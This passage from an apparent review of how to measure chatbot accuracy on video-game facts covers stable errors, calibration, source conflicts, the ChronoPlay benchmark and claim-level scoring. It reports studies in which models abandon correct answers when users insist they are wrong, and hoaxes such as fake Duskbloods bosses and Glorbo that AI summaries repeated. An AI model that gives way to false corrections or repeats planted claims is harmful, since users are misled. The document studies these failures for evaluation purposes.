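| Which Pokémon does the player obtain in the Acqua Mines in Pokémon Prism? | Geodude (3), Zubat (2), Onix (2), Machop, Diglett, Larvitar | 30% | 1.70 |
| Which of the Orbital Command's abilities brings in extra minerals in StarCraft II? | Salvage (9), MULE (1) | 90% | 0.33 |

The most common answer is right for the first question and wrong for the other two. A rule that flags anything below 80% agreement would catch Geodude but miss Salvage, which is a misattribution. Semantic entropy also makes Salvage look fairly safe, at 0.33 on a scale that runs to 2.30 for ten different answers. SelfCheckGPT would do no better, because if the saved answer is Salvage, eight of the other nine support it and its inconsistency score is only 1/9, or 0.11. A majority vote would discard the one right answer.

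Errors like this are stable because training has made one wrong answer the most probable. I expect this to be common with outdated answers, since a model whose training text mostly gave the Spore Crawler 400 hit points will keep producing that number. Facts carried over from a more famous game should be stable for the same reason. Invented details probably vary more, because many made-up names fit a sentence equally well. No published study seems to have measured this for games.

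Research on other subjects confirms that stable errors are a serious problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts from those that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36–0.54 on the stable ones. The low scores on stable errors almost follow from the definition of semantic entropy, which is lowest when every answer agrees. But asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on stable errors (0.53–0.75) than on varying ones (0.67–0.85).

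Larger models made fewer errors that varied when a question was repeated, but about as many that stayed the same. As models improve, repeating a question may therefore reveal a smaller share of the remaining errors.

Even when a model gives the same answer on most attempts, that answer can be wrong about half the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 attempts at each question. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the results on a set of graduate-level science questions, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. These were hard multiple-choice questions, and part of the agreement came from the position of the options, so the error rate may be different for free-text questions about games.

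On the easier trivia questions, agreement did better but still missed errors. Meyer and colleagues found that three extra attempts all repeated the original answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Agreement had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, well below those for stated confidence. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.85.

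Comparing the answer with a different model's catches stable errors better and avoids the risk of a model favouring its own output. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made stable errors. But Ding found that GPT and Claude models sometimes shared wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Two models that learned about a game from the same outdated wiki could also both repeat its mistakes.

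### Giving way to false corrections

Players test a chatbot's confidence by asking "Are you sure?" or telling it that it is wrong. This test would be useful if models kept their right answers and dropped their wrong ones.

Cabello and colleagues ran an early test of this on the ChatGPT of December 2022. They staged the conversation in three steps, first asking what ChatGPT knew about Pokémon, then having it predict battles, and finally introducing made-up creatures. They checked its replies by hand against Bulbapedia, a Pokémon wiki. It predicted 5 of 6 battles correctly when they varied the types, 6 of 6 for levels, 6 of 7 for weather and 6 of 6 for conditions such as sleep. (These add up to 25 battles, though the paper's text says 24.)

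The score for levels may be too high. In one printed reply, ChatGPT favoured a level-1 Squirtle over a level-5 Charmander, claiming that Squirtle's low level made it less vulnerable, when a low level makes a Pokémon more vulnerable.

When contradicted, ChatGPT changed its answers about match-ups but not its list of types. It agreed that Fire is weak against Grass, but in the same reply it correctly listed Fire's weaknesses as Water, Ground and Rock. So a model that changes its answer when contradicted may still be able to produce the correct information, and its original answer wasn't necessarily a guess.

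Newer models can also give way, and the wording matters a great deal. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave models 200 maths and reasoning questions and then challenged every answer in two separate ways:

| Model | Right at first | Dropped after "Are you sure?" | Dropped after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 |
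| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 |

None of these models corrected more than 11 wrong answers under either challenge. Testing only one of the two phrases would have given the wrong idea of whether Claude or GPT was more stable. These results may not hold for game facts, which a model can't recalculate.

A challenge that names an alternative answer usually has more effect than "Are you sure?" alone. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models and found that naming an answer raised the share of replies that adopted the user's answer by 14 to 50 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore test "Are you sure?" separately from "No, it's Salvage", and use the same wording for every model.

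The evaluator should also count the wrong answers that a challenge repairs. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for whether the challenge helps overall. Let *a* be the share of answers that were right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it drops. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

and the challenge helps if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B, a small model, corrected 43% of its wrong answers and dropped 14% of its right ones, so its break-even point was 76%. It had started at 66% and gained 5.7 points. When Lee limited its replies to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12% of its wrong answers and gained nothing.

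In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two other small models did much worse, dropping 42–43% of their right answers and correcting only 12–14% of their wrong ones. Their break-even points were therefore about 23% and 25%, and a challenge would have lowered their accuracy on any test where they started above that. Correction rates are probably low for rare game facts too. Lee's questions had four options, so a model that abandoned a wrong one had only three left to choose from.

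### Calibration and choosing what to check

A stated confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the answers to which the model gives 80%, for example, 80% should be correct. An evaluator can test this by grading the answers against an authoritative source and sorting them by stated confidence. Here is a constructed example with 100 answers about a game:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Share right |
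|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 60 | 97% | 48 | 80% |
| 50–89% | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% |
| 0–49% | 10 | 30% | 5 | 50% |

The model is overconfident in the first two rows and underconfident in the third. The *expected calibration error* is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each row's share of the answers. Here it is 0.6 × 17 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20, or about 15 points. Subtracting the overall accuracy (71%) from the average confidence (82%) gives 11 points, because the underconfident row cancels some of the overconfidence. The expected calibration error also depends on where the evaluator sets the boundaries between rows.

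The *Brier score*, which needs no rows, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The best two scored 0.103.

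The worst model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident on questions such as what the fifth word is in a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book. Questions about rare game facts are similar, because a model that hasn't memorized the answer has little basis for working it out.

Current models also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to calibrated. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be far larger on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 87 open mathematical conjectures to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. It put its chance of resolving them at 62% on average and resolved 10% of them.

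Even a poorly calibrated model's confidence can help an evaluator decide which answers to check. In the constructed example, the 40 answers with a confidence below 90% contain 17 of the 29 errors, whereas a random 40 would contain about 12. But a model that gave every answer a confidence of 71% would be perfectly calibrated, and its confidence would not help the evaluator choose which answers to check. An evaluator who wants to use confidence this way should therefore report the AUROC as well as the calibration error.

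The other 12 errors are among the answers with the highest confidence, so the evaluator also has to check a random sample of those to find out that about a fifth are wrong. Stable errors are likely to be in this group, and a chatbot that declined to answer below a confidence cut-off would still make them.

The reference answers also need checking, because a right answer marked wrong makes the model look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues found that their matching program had rejected four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Claude's. They also showed that rewording the request for confidence, while keeping the answers fixed, moved 4–9% of the answers across an 80% confidence cut-off. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) therefore recommends checking confidence scores with the same prompt that will be used in practice.

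For games, this means testing well-known and obscure titles separately. The Pokémon questions by Ashok and colleagues would work well, because people have already graded four models' answers to them. If GPT-5.6-sol were calibrated, its confidence on the ROM-hack questions would average 29%, the share it got right.

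## When sources are out of date, in conflict or false

Even a test of a model's confidence needs correct answers from some source to compare it with. A chatbot that searches also has to choose its sources, usually within seconds. The pages it finds may predate the latest patch or contradict each other, or a fan may have made them up. An evaluator has more time and can check a claim in the game's files or by playing the game.

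### What each source can establish

| Source | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Game files | Exact values and complete lists for one version | Unused content, values kept on the maker's servers, old copies |
| Observed play | What really happens in the tester's version | Chance, misread events, too few attempts |
| Patch notes | What the makers say they changed, and when | Unlisted changes, later hotfixes |
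| Official guides | Official names and intended effects | Bugs, and patches that came out after the guide |
| Maintained wikis | Broad coverage, often including older versions | Delays after a patch, few editors for small games |
| Forum posts | Leads on behaviour that nobody has documented | Guesses, jokes, no version number |

Game files can mislead evaluators because they can contain things that players never encounter. The code of Pokémon Red includes a sixteenth type, Bird, that no regular Pokémon has. An evaluator who counted the types in the code would mark the correct answer, fifteen, as wrong.

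Official descriptions of a game can be wrong. In Pokémon Red, the move Focus Energy is supposed to raise the user's chance of a critical hit, which does extra damage, but a programming error makes it divide that chance by four. Players need to know what the move actually does, so here observed play should overrule the official description. A good reference answer would mention both the intended effect and the real one.

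Observed play is much weaker evidence that something can't happen. An item with a 1% drop rate will still fail to drop in 300 straight fights about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Patch notes list changes, so a reader looking for a current value has to find the last note that mentions it and trust that there have been no unannounced changes since. Patch notes can also go out of date quickly. The notes for StarCraft II patch 5.0.16 were wrong about the Ghost as soon as a hotfix arrived.

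Wikis are probably the most useful source for a chatbot, since they explain the rules in ordinary sentences that a search can find. But some wikis aren't meant to be accurate. PC Gamer reported that Google gave a release date for a Bugsnax sequel that the game's developers weren't making. The date came from Idea Wiki, where people write up games they have imagined. Google showed it in a featured snippet, a passage copied from a web page, rather than in a chatbot's answer.

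### One move, three right answers

Knock Off is a Pokémon attack that also knocks away the item the target is holding. Its base power, the number that goes into the damage calculation, was 20 until Generation V, the games of 2010 to 2012. For Generation VII, Serebii's *Knock Off* page gives 65, and adds 50% if the target has an item:

| Version | Target holds no item | Target holds an item |
|---|---|---|
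| Generation V | 20 | 20 |
| Generation VII | 65 | 97.5 |

The question "How strong is Knock Off?" therefore has three defensible answers. The answer 20 is right for somebody replaying Pokémon Black but outdated for somebody playing Pokémon Sun. A chatbot that always trusted the newest page would give the Pokémon Black player the wrong number. Trusting the newest page works better for StarCraft II, because Blizzard updates everybody's copy.

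Serebii has a separate page for each generation, so a search for the move can return several pages that disagree, though each is correct for its own generation. The conflict disappears if the model is given the generation that each page describes. But retrieval systems usually cut pages into short passages, and Serebii's pages are very long and name the generation near the top, so most passages don't include it. Developers should copy the generation into every passage.

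Even specifying the generation may not be precise enough. On Serebii's page, the table of Pokémon that learn the move by gaining levels has separate columns for Sun and Moon, Ultra Sun and Ultra Moon, and Let's Go, which are all from the same generation.

An evaluator should put the version and any condition in the question, such as "In Pokémon Sun, what is the base power of Knock Off against a target that holds no item?" The reference answer is then 65. Real players often leave the version out. A test that imitates them can leave it out too, but the evaluator should then give full credit to any answer that is right for the version it names. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to mark an answer of "20" that names no version.

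### How ChronoPlay builds its questions

ChronoPlay, which He and colleagues published in October 2025, is the most thorough attempt so far to keep a test of game knowledge up to date. It covers Dying Light 2, a zombie game with years of updates; Dune: Awakening, an online survival game that had just come out; and PUBG Mobile, a shooter that changes every season.

| | Dying Light 2 | Dune: Awakening | PUBG Mobile |
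|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 – July 2025 | June – August 2025 | January 2024 – July 2025 |
| Wiki documents | 310 | 3,377 | 142 |
| Official update articles | 199 | 43 | 27 |
| Player posts | 10,478 | 37,079 | 60,632 |
| Questions | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| Phases | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The facts come from the wikis and the official updates. The player posts, mainly from Reddit, Discord and Twitch, supply only the style and subjects of the questions. This is a good use for them, because a player who is wrong about a game can still ask a realistic question about it.

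GPT-4o turns each player's question into a template by replacing the names in it with blanks. If the post reveals enough about the player, GPT-4o also writes a short description of them. To make a new question, it fills in a template and invents an answer. A program uses this invented pair only as a search query to find real passages on the same subject. GPT-4o then writes the final question and its reference answer from those passages. It also rates the result from 0 to 2, and the program keeps only questions rated 2.

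One instruction to GPT-4o forbids version numbers in the questions. This makes them sound natural and does limited harm within ChronoPlay, because each question belongs to a dated set with its own documents. But anyone who later reuses the questions with a chatbot that searches the web will get answers about a different version of the game. Each question takes its date from its most recent dated passage, so a question with no dated passages has no date.

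The published prompts also contain no instructions for GPT-4o on handling passages that disagree. For example, they don't instruct it to prefer a patch note with the new value over a wiki page with the old one.

### What the update rule misses

When a game's makers publish an update, a program lists the entities it names, such as characters, items and places. It has already made such a list for every question. Any question that shares at least one entity with the update counts as stale:

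stale questions = { *d* : σ(*d*) ∩ σ(update) ≠ ∅ }

Here σ(*d*) is the set of entities in question *d*, and σ(update) is the set of entities in the announcement. GPT-4o replaces the stale questions with new ones on the same topics, and the other questions stay.

The rule is cheap, and it catches the obvious cases. But an update can change an answer without naming anything in the question. One real change to Pokémon shows this well. Knock Off is a Dark attack, and until Generation V it did half damage to Registeel, a Steel type. In Generation VI, Steel lost its resistance to Dark. Suppose that the makers had announced such changes in patch notes:

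| Constructed announcement | Question in the test | Shared entity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock Off now has a power of 65 | What is the base power of Knock Off? | Knock Off | Rightly replaced |
| Knock Off has a new animation | What is the base power of Knock Off? | Knock Off | Replaced for no reason |
| Steel no longer resists Dark | Does Registeel resist Knock Off? | None | Wrongly kept |

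The unnecessary replacement wastes some work. The wrongly kept question is worse, because its reference answer, "yes", is now false, and the test will penalise models that answer according to the current rule.

A name change has the same effect, since a program that treats "Calldown: Extra Supplies" and "Extra Supplies" as different entities will find no overlap. Changes that the makers don't announce never trigger the rule. The program that lists the entities also makes mistakes. The three experts who checked 210 questions accepted its lists only 91–93% of the time, under a lenient standard.

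He and colleagues don't report how many outdated questions the rule leaves in the test. The experts had the source documents beside each question, so they could easily have approved an answer that matched an outdated document.

Even when the rule works, the replacement may be wrong. The program adds the announcement to its collection of documents but removes nothing, so the old wiki page is still there when GPT-4o searches for material for the new question. The chatbots being tested search the same collection. None of the four search methods in the study ranks documents by date, so a passage with the old value may come first.

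A few outdated reference answers can hide a large difference between models. Suppose a patch changes the answers to 100 of 1,000 questions, and an evaluator corrects 50 of them but misses the other 50. A model that gives the current answer to every question scores 95%, because its answers to the 50 missed questions are marked wrong. A model that gives the pre-patch answer to every question also scores 95%, because it loses the 50 corrected questions but gets credit for the 50 outdated answers. If all the reference answers were current, the first model would score 100% and the second 90%.

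An evaluator could improve the rule by adding related entities to each question. If the entry for Knock Off included Dark and the one for Registeel included Steel, the rule would catch the third case in the table, but it would also replace every question about a Dark attack. If the evaluator has tables from the game's files, a better method is to regenerate all the answers after each patch and see which have changed. For facts that exist only in prose, somebody should check a random sample of the questions that the rule kept.

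### ChronoPlay's results

He and colleagues measured how well four search methods found the passages behind each question. *Recall at three* is the share of those passages that appear among the first three results. The table takes the best of the four methods in each phase:

| Game | Weakest phase | Strongest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Dying Light 2 | 0.419 | 0.551 |
| Dune: Awakening | 0.343 | 0.381 |
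| PUBG Mobile | 0.338 | 0.578 |

These figures are low, though not as bad as they look. The published scores imply that every question about PUBG Mobile has three reference passages, so a recall of 0.338 means the search found about one of the three on average. In that phase, the first result was a reference passage for 49% of the questions. A retrieved passage that contains the answer still counts as a miss if GPT-4o didn't use it to write the question. This may be common, because wikis tend to repeat patch notes.

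The search in the Minecraft study by Thakur and colleagues succeeded 91% of the time, but that figure isn't directly comparable because each question in that test needed only one passage.

The search method BGE-M3 had a recall at three of only 0.03–0.07 on Dune: Awakening. He et al. suggest that the game's many unusual names caused the low scores. A set-up fault seems at least as likely, because the method's first result was wrong for every question in all six phases, while its second to fifth results were sometimes right.

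The phases in ChronoPlay mark changes in what players ask about, so a fall in these scores is not necessarily the effect of a patch. The largest fall, from 0.578 to 0.338, came between the third and fourth phases of PUBG Mobile, when there was no game update. Players' interests had shifted, and 48.2% of the questions were new. In Dying Light 2, recall fell when questions about game mechanics rose from about 18% to 31% of the total. Answers to these questions are harder to search for than answers about system requirements.

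So ChronoPlay can't measure how much a patch lowers a chatbot's accuracy. To measure this, an evaluator should ask the chatbot about facts that the patch changed and facts that it didn't, both before and after the patch.

Six models then answered the questions, each with the top three passages from one search method. GPT-4o did best on correctness and Gemini 2.5 Flash on faithfulness. He and colleagues chart the correctness scores for each phase. These scores are probably too low, because their judge model marked wrong many answers that experts accepted, but the changes between phases are still informative.

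In PUBG Mobile, the search did slightly better in the third phase than in the first, yet every model's correctness was clearly lower. He et al. conclude that the later questions needed more reasoning. Outdated documents could also explain the drop, because game updates were the main reason for new questions in the third phase (34.4% of its questions) and the old documents were still in the collection. The published figures can't separate the two explanations.

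GPT-4o's answers about crashes in PUBG Mobile were faithful to the documents it was given but mostly wrong, because the search mostly returned the wrong documents. Its search score was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The documents themselves may have been accurate, since a correct fix for a different crash would also lead to a wrong answer.

### Made-up bosses with real citations

In July 2026, John Walker of the gaming site Kotaku asked Google which bosses were the hardest in The Duskbloods. The game was not out, and its developer, FromSoftware, had not announced any bosses. The answer from Google's Gemini listed three, including the "Dawn-Eater Abomination", which supposedly multiplies and fights in a cramped arena.

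Walker then said he was stuck on its second stage because too many small enemies kept appearing. Gemini advised him to run to the narrow entry stairs, so that the enemies would come at him in a line, and to attack the boss only once they were dead.

Reddit users had invented the bosses while they waited for news of the game. They ranked the bosses and wrote guides to beating them, a joke they called "Duskposting". Ian Walker had reported on it a day earlier for Video Game Town, and Kotaku credits that report. Gemini's citations all led to the same Reddit community.

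A faithfulness check would pass the three names, because the cited posts contain them. The advice about the stairs may have come from the posts too, or Gemini may have added it, and an evaluator would have to read the threads to find out. A citation shows only where a statement came from, so the player still has to judge whether the people who wrote it were well informed.

It is easy to fool chatbots about unreleased games because there are no true pages to find alongside the jokes. A search for the hardest boss in The Duskbloods will find the joke posts about it. A single false page may be enough to mislead a chatbot. Walker recalls that the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a made-up article about hot-dog-eating tech journalists on a personal blog, and that Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours.

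People have also planted false claims about games. According to GTA BOOM, the YouTuber Jeffrey Phillips claimed from July to late September 2025 that Grand Theft Auto VI would have a button for twerking. Phillips posted about it on Reddit and X a couple of times a day, made TikTok videos and drew fake controller layouts, until Google's AI summaries repeated the claim. When asked for proof on Reddit, Phillips said the developer had called. Gamepressure points out that many people used to add "Reddit" to their searches to find real players' opinions, which is partly why Google made an agreement with the site. That agreement then made Reddit a better place to plant false claims.

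The best-known precedent is from 2023, before most search engines had chatbots. A World of Warcraft player noticed that automated news sites were turning Reddit threads into articles, and wrote an excited post about a made-up feature called Glorbo. The site Zleague soon published an article about players' excitement, as PC Gamer's *WoW players spring trap on hapless AI article generators* describes. The article also repeated other players' joking worries that Glorbo was overpowered. PC Gamer's *It's Glorbin' Time again!* reports that Destiny 2 players later fooled an AI site with a made-up boss of the same name.

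The Glorbo hoax fooled an article generator, but it showed two problems with sources that matter for chatbots too. A World of Warcraft developer joined in on Twitter, so a post by someone who works on the game isn't necessarily reliable. After Zleague published its article, a search could find Glorbo on two sites, but both pages came from the same joke. An evaluator who requires two sources for a fact has to check that neither copied the other.

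Fiction can become a false source even when it isn't written as a prank. In June 2026, Futurism reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had presented monsters from the SCP horror stories as real. These stories take the form of research records, so they look like documentation.

Google's AI Overviews have also repeatedly given bad advice about a real game, the small indie title Trash Goblin. Al-Sibai, in *Google's AI Is Committing a Unique Evil*, credits the journalist Stephen Totilo with discovering this. There may have been too few good pages about the game for the search to find.

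### Assistants inside the game

An assistant that can see the player's screen has a source that ordinary chatbots lack. If the player points to a number on the screen, the assistant can read the value for that player's version of the game, even if a wiki page is out of date. Microsoft began testing such an assistant, Gaming Copilot, with some Windows players in August 2025. According to Xbox (2025), it used screenshots and live play to work out what players were talking about, so they didn't have to describe it.

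A chatbot that answers from a screenshot can also mistake one building or item for another and then give a true fact about the wrong thing. An evaluator would therefore have to save the screenshot with each question and grade the identification separately from the fact.

Xbox's launch announcement, *Your Personal Gaming Sidekick Awaits* (September 2025), promotes help with what is on the screen, game recommendations and a voice mode. These features don't show how often the assistant is right. An accuracy figure from Microsoft would be useful only if the company also listed the games and versions tested, the questions asked and the marking rules.

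Microsoft has since given up on much of the project. In May 2026, the new head of Xbox, Asha Sharma, announced that the company would wind down the mobile version and stop developing the console version, according to Engadget's *Xbox is ditching Microsoft's Copilot AI*. The announcement didn't mention the PC version, which Digital Citizen's *Microsoft is retiring Gaming Copilot on Xbox* listed as "not clearly addressed yet".

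According to *It Was An Xbox Decision* (Parreno, 2026), Sharma later said console players weren't excited about the assistant. That is a reason to cancel a product, but it doesn't show whether the answers were good.

### Choosing a source and dropping questions

The best source depends on the question, so an evaluator should choose one for each kind before writing any reference answers:

| Kind of question | Authoritative source | Check against |
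|---|---|---|
| A number or a list | Data files of the stated version | The game's own screens |
| What happens when two things interact | A recorded test in the stated version | Patch notes |
| What a patch changed | The files before and after the patch | Patch notes |
| What an unreleased game will contain | The makers' announcements up to a stated date | Their official website |

If a released game's files aren't available, the most trusted source for facts about it should be a recorded test, followed by the patch notes, a maintained wiki page that names the game version it covers, and an official guide for that version. A forum post should never settle a fact by itself, but if it includes a recording of the game in a known version, the recording counts as observed play.

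A chatbot that searches usually can't open the game's files or test anything in the game, so for most questions it has to start with patch notes and wikis. When these sources disagree, it should say which version each value belongs to instead of quietly picking one. If only forum posts mention something, it should say so.

When an evaluator's source and the check disagree, somebody who knows the game should test the disputed fact in the stated version. If nobody can, for instance because the old servers have been shut down, the evaluator should drop the question. The evaluator should also drop a question if the fact appears on only one page and that page doesn't give a version, unless somebody can confirm the fact in the game.

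The evaluator should do this before testing any model. If a model's answer later reveals a mistake in a reference answer, the evaluator should correct the reference answer or drop the question for every model. But people tend to investigate only the answers marked wrong, so these corrections mostly raise scores. This is another reason to check a random sample of the answers marked right.

Dropping questions can also inflate a model's score, if the model would have got them wrong. Suppose an evaluator drops 40 of 1,000 questions and a model gets 700 of the other 960 right, or 73%. Its score on all 1,000 would have been between 70% and 74%. Evaluators will probably drop more questions about obscure games than about famous ones, so they should publish the number dropped for each game.

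## Whether short-question scores predict errors in full answers

A player who asks a chatbot how to defend a new base in StarCraft II gets several paragraphs about buildings, upgrades and tactics. Most tests of game knowledge use questions that call for only one name or one number.

The main argument for short questions is that a program can mark thousands of them against the game's data. Each question also requires the model to give a particular fact, which it could leave out of a paragraph if it didn't know it. A model that hasn't learned a building's hit points is unlikely to get them right in either format, so scores on short questions and full answers should be correlated.

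Short-question scores may not predict errors in full answers, because in a paragraph the model chooses most of the facts. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of particular people. The average answer contained 26 to 41 separate facts in 111 to 155 words, depending on the system. The requests specified none of these facts, and any of them could be wrong. But a model may choose details it is likely to get right, which would make its paragraphs more accurate than its short answers.

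An evaluator needs to know whether a model that gives a fact correctly in a short answer also gets it right in a paragraph, and whether the details it adds to the paragraph are true.

### The same facts asked both ways

ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, compared short and long answers on the same facts. They took 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them widely read and half obscure, and had an OpenAI model write five short questions about each. A longer question then asked for the same five facts together. Sixteen small open-weight models answered both versions, and a judge model marked every fact right or wrong.

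Nearly all the models did better on the short questions. For virtually every model, 73–78% of the facts got the same mark in both versions. Here is a constructed example with typical scores, for 100 facts:

| | Long answer: right | Long answer: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer: right | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Short answer: wrong | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The short score of 45% predicts the long score of 40% fairly well, but it predicts much less reliably which facts the model will get right. Of the 45 facts the model got right in the short version, it got 15 wrong in the long one.

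Some of this inconsistency is probably grading error. The judge disagreed with a person on 8% of the short answers and about 5% of the long ones. If those mistakes were independent, a perfectly consistent model would still get different marks on about 12% of the facts, compared with the 22–27% the study found.

ul Islam and colleagues emphasise that the models were wrong both times more often than they were right both times. This follows from the low scores alone. Their measure is the share of facts right both times minus the share wrong both times, which always equals the short score plus the long score minus 1. It is negative whenever the two scores average less than 50%. The 73–78% doesn't carry over to stronger models either, since a model that scored 95% on both versions would have to get the same mark on at least 90% of the facts.

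In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Position itself may have lowered accuracy, but the OpenAI model may also have put the best-known fact first in each set. The paper doesn't give short-question accuracy by position, which would help to distinguish these explanations. Accuracy was also higher after a run of right answers (57% after four) and lower after a run of wrong ones (24% after three). Early mistakes may cause later ones, but the same pattern would appear if the models knew some topics better than others.

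Min and colleagues also found more errors towards the end of biographies. They suggest this happens because early mistakes lead to later ones and because biographies tend to start with facts such as nationality and profession, which are common in training text.

The study by ul Islam and colleagues can't show how accurate the details that models add on their own are, because the researchers listed the five facts in the long question and told the models to give only those. It also has no category for video games. Robertson and colleagues asked for answers closer to ordinary prose, but checked only three facts in each.

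More reasoning may help short answers and harm long ones. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering helped models recall single facts. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and raised its reasoning effort from "minimal" to "low". The share of false claims rose from 4.5% to 8.2% with their standard prompt, and precision fell with all four prompts they tried. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to extra speculative detail. The models and facts differed between the two studies, so the contrast is only a reason to test short and long answers with the same settings.

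### Scoring an answer claim by claim

To measure the details that a model adds, an evaluator has to check the whole answer. FActScore introduced the approach that most later methods follow. For a game, it would work like this:

1. Split the answer into claims, each with one piece of information.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It" becomes "the Planetary Fortress", and any condition stays with the claim.
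3. Drop advice and opinions, which no source can settle.
4. Compare each claim with the authoritative source and label it supported, contradicted or not found.

Whole sentences are too coarse a unit for measuring factual errors, because a single sentence can be partly right. In biographies written by an earlier version of ChatGPT, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

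Min and colleagues labeled each relevant claim either supported or not supported, using Wikipedia as the source. An answer's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported, and a system's score was its average across the questions it didn't decline to answer. ChatGPT scored 58% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%.

Perplexity's results also show why short answers can be a poor guide for a chatbot with search. Earlier studies had found that retrieval kept short answers accurate even for rare subjects, but Perplexity's score on the biographies fell by half between the most common and the rarest people. The studies used different systems and questions, but obscure games could well show a similar difference.

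Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so later methods use language models for most of the work. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) has a model split an answer into facts, search the web for each one and judge it from the results. For evaluators who have a game's data files, those files are a better source than an open web search, which can return outdated wiki pages and jokes.

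### An answer about the Planetary Fortress

In StarCraft II, a Terran player can upgrade a Command Center, the main building of a base, to either an Orbital Command or a Planetary Fortress. Suppose a player asks how to protect a distant base in an ordinary match, and a chatbot gives this constructed answer:

> You can upgrade the Command Center to a Planetary Fortress, which has powerful weapons. An upgrade from the Engineering Bay increases its attack range by 1. Neosteel Armor gives it 2 more armor and room for more SCVs. Bastion Plating doubles the speed of repairs. If cloaked units attack, you can reveal them with the Fortress's Scanner Sweep. This is the best way to hold a distant base.

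SCVs are the Terrans' workers, and Bastion Plating is an invented name. The last sentence is an opinion, so the evaluator drops it. That leaves eight claims:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| A Command Center can become a Planetary Fortress | Supported |
| The Planetary Fortress has weapons | Supported |
| An upgrade adds 1 to the Planetary Fortress's attack range | Supported |
| The Engineering Bay provides that range upgrade | Supported |
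| Neosteel Armor adds 2 to the Planetary Fortress's armor | Supported |
| Neosteel Armor gives the Planetary Fortress room for more SCVs | Supported |
| Bastion Plating doubles the speed of repairs to the Planetary Fortress | Not found |
| The Planetary Fortress can use Scanner Sweep to reveal cloaked units | Contradicted |

The StarCraft Wiki on Fandom supports the first six claims. In a real test, the evaluator would also check the numbers against the game files for the stated patch. Scanner Sweep reveals cloaked units, but it belongs to the Orbital Command, so the last claim is a misattribution.

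An answer with six supported claims out of eight has a precision of 0.75. If the evaluator decided beforehand that a good answer needs ten facts, and the six supported claims are all among them, recall is 0.6 and the F1 score is 0.67.

FActScore measures only precision, so a very short answer can get a perfect score. The SAFE paper adds a version of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a fixed number K and capped at 1, and combines it with precision in a score called F1@K. With K set to 10, the Fortress answer gets the same 0.67. It would get 0.86 with K at 6 and 0.43 with K at 20.

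Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VeriFact* that using the same K for every question overestimates coverage on simple questions and underestimates it on complex ones. They instead built lists of reference facts for 1,096 real questions. Some lists came from highly rated Reddit answers. Others came from four language models' answers and included only the facts that a web search supported. Models with the highest precision didn't always have the highest recall. For an obscure game, lists drawn from models' answers would probably leave out facts that the models don't know, so someone who knows the game should write the lists.

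### When one wrong claim ruins the plan

The Fortress answer may be less useful than its precision of 0.75 suggests. A player who relies on it may have no way to see cloaked attackers, and the Fortress can't shoot at units that the player can't detect. The extra armor and range won't solve that. If the answer had got the armor bonus wrong instead, its precision would be the same, but the player would hardly notice.

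FActScore can't distinguish these answers because it gives every claim equal weight. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists this among the method's basic assumptions. Equal weighting is reasonable for biographies, where few facts depend on each other, but one wrong step can make a plan fail.

Before testing any model, the evaluator could mark the essential facts for each question, such as how to detect cloaked units. An answer would then fail if it got any of them wrong, whatever its precision. It should also fail if it adds a false claim that would stop the plan from working, and someone who knows the game would have to judge whether a claim does that.

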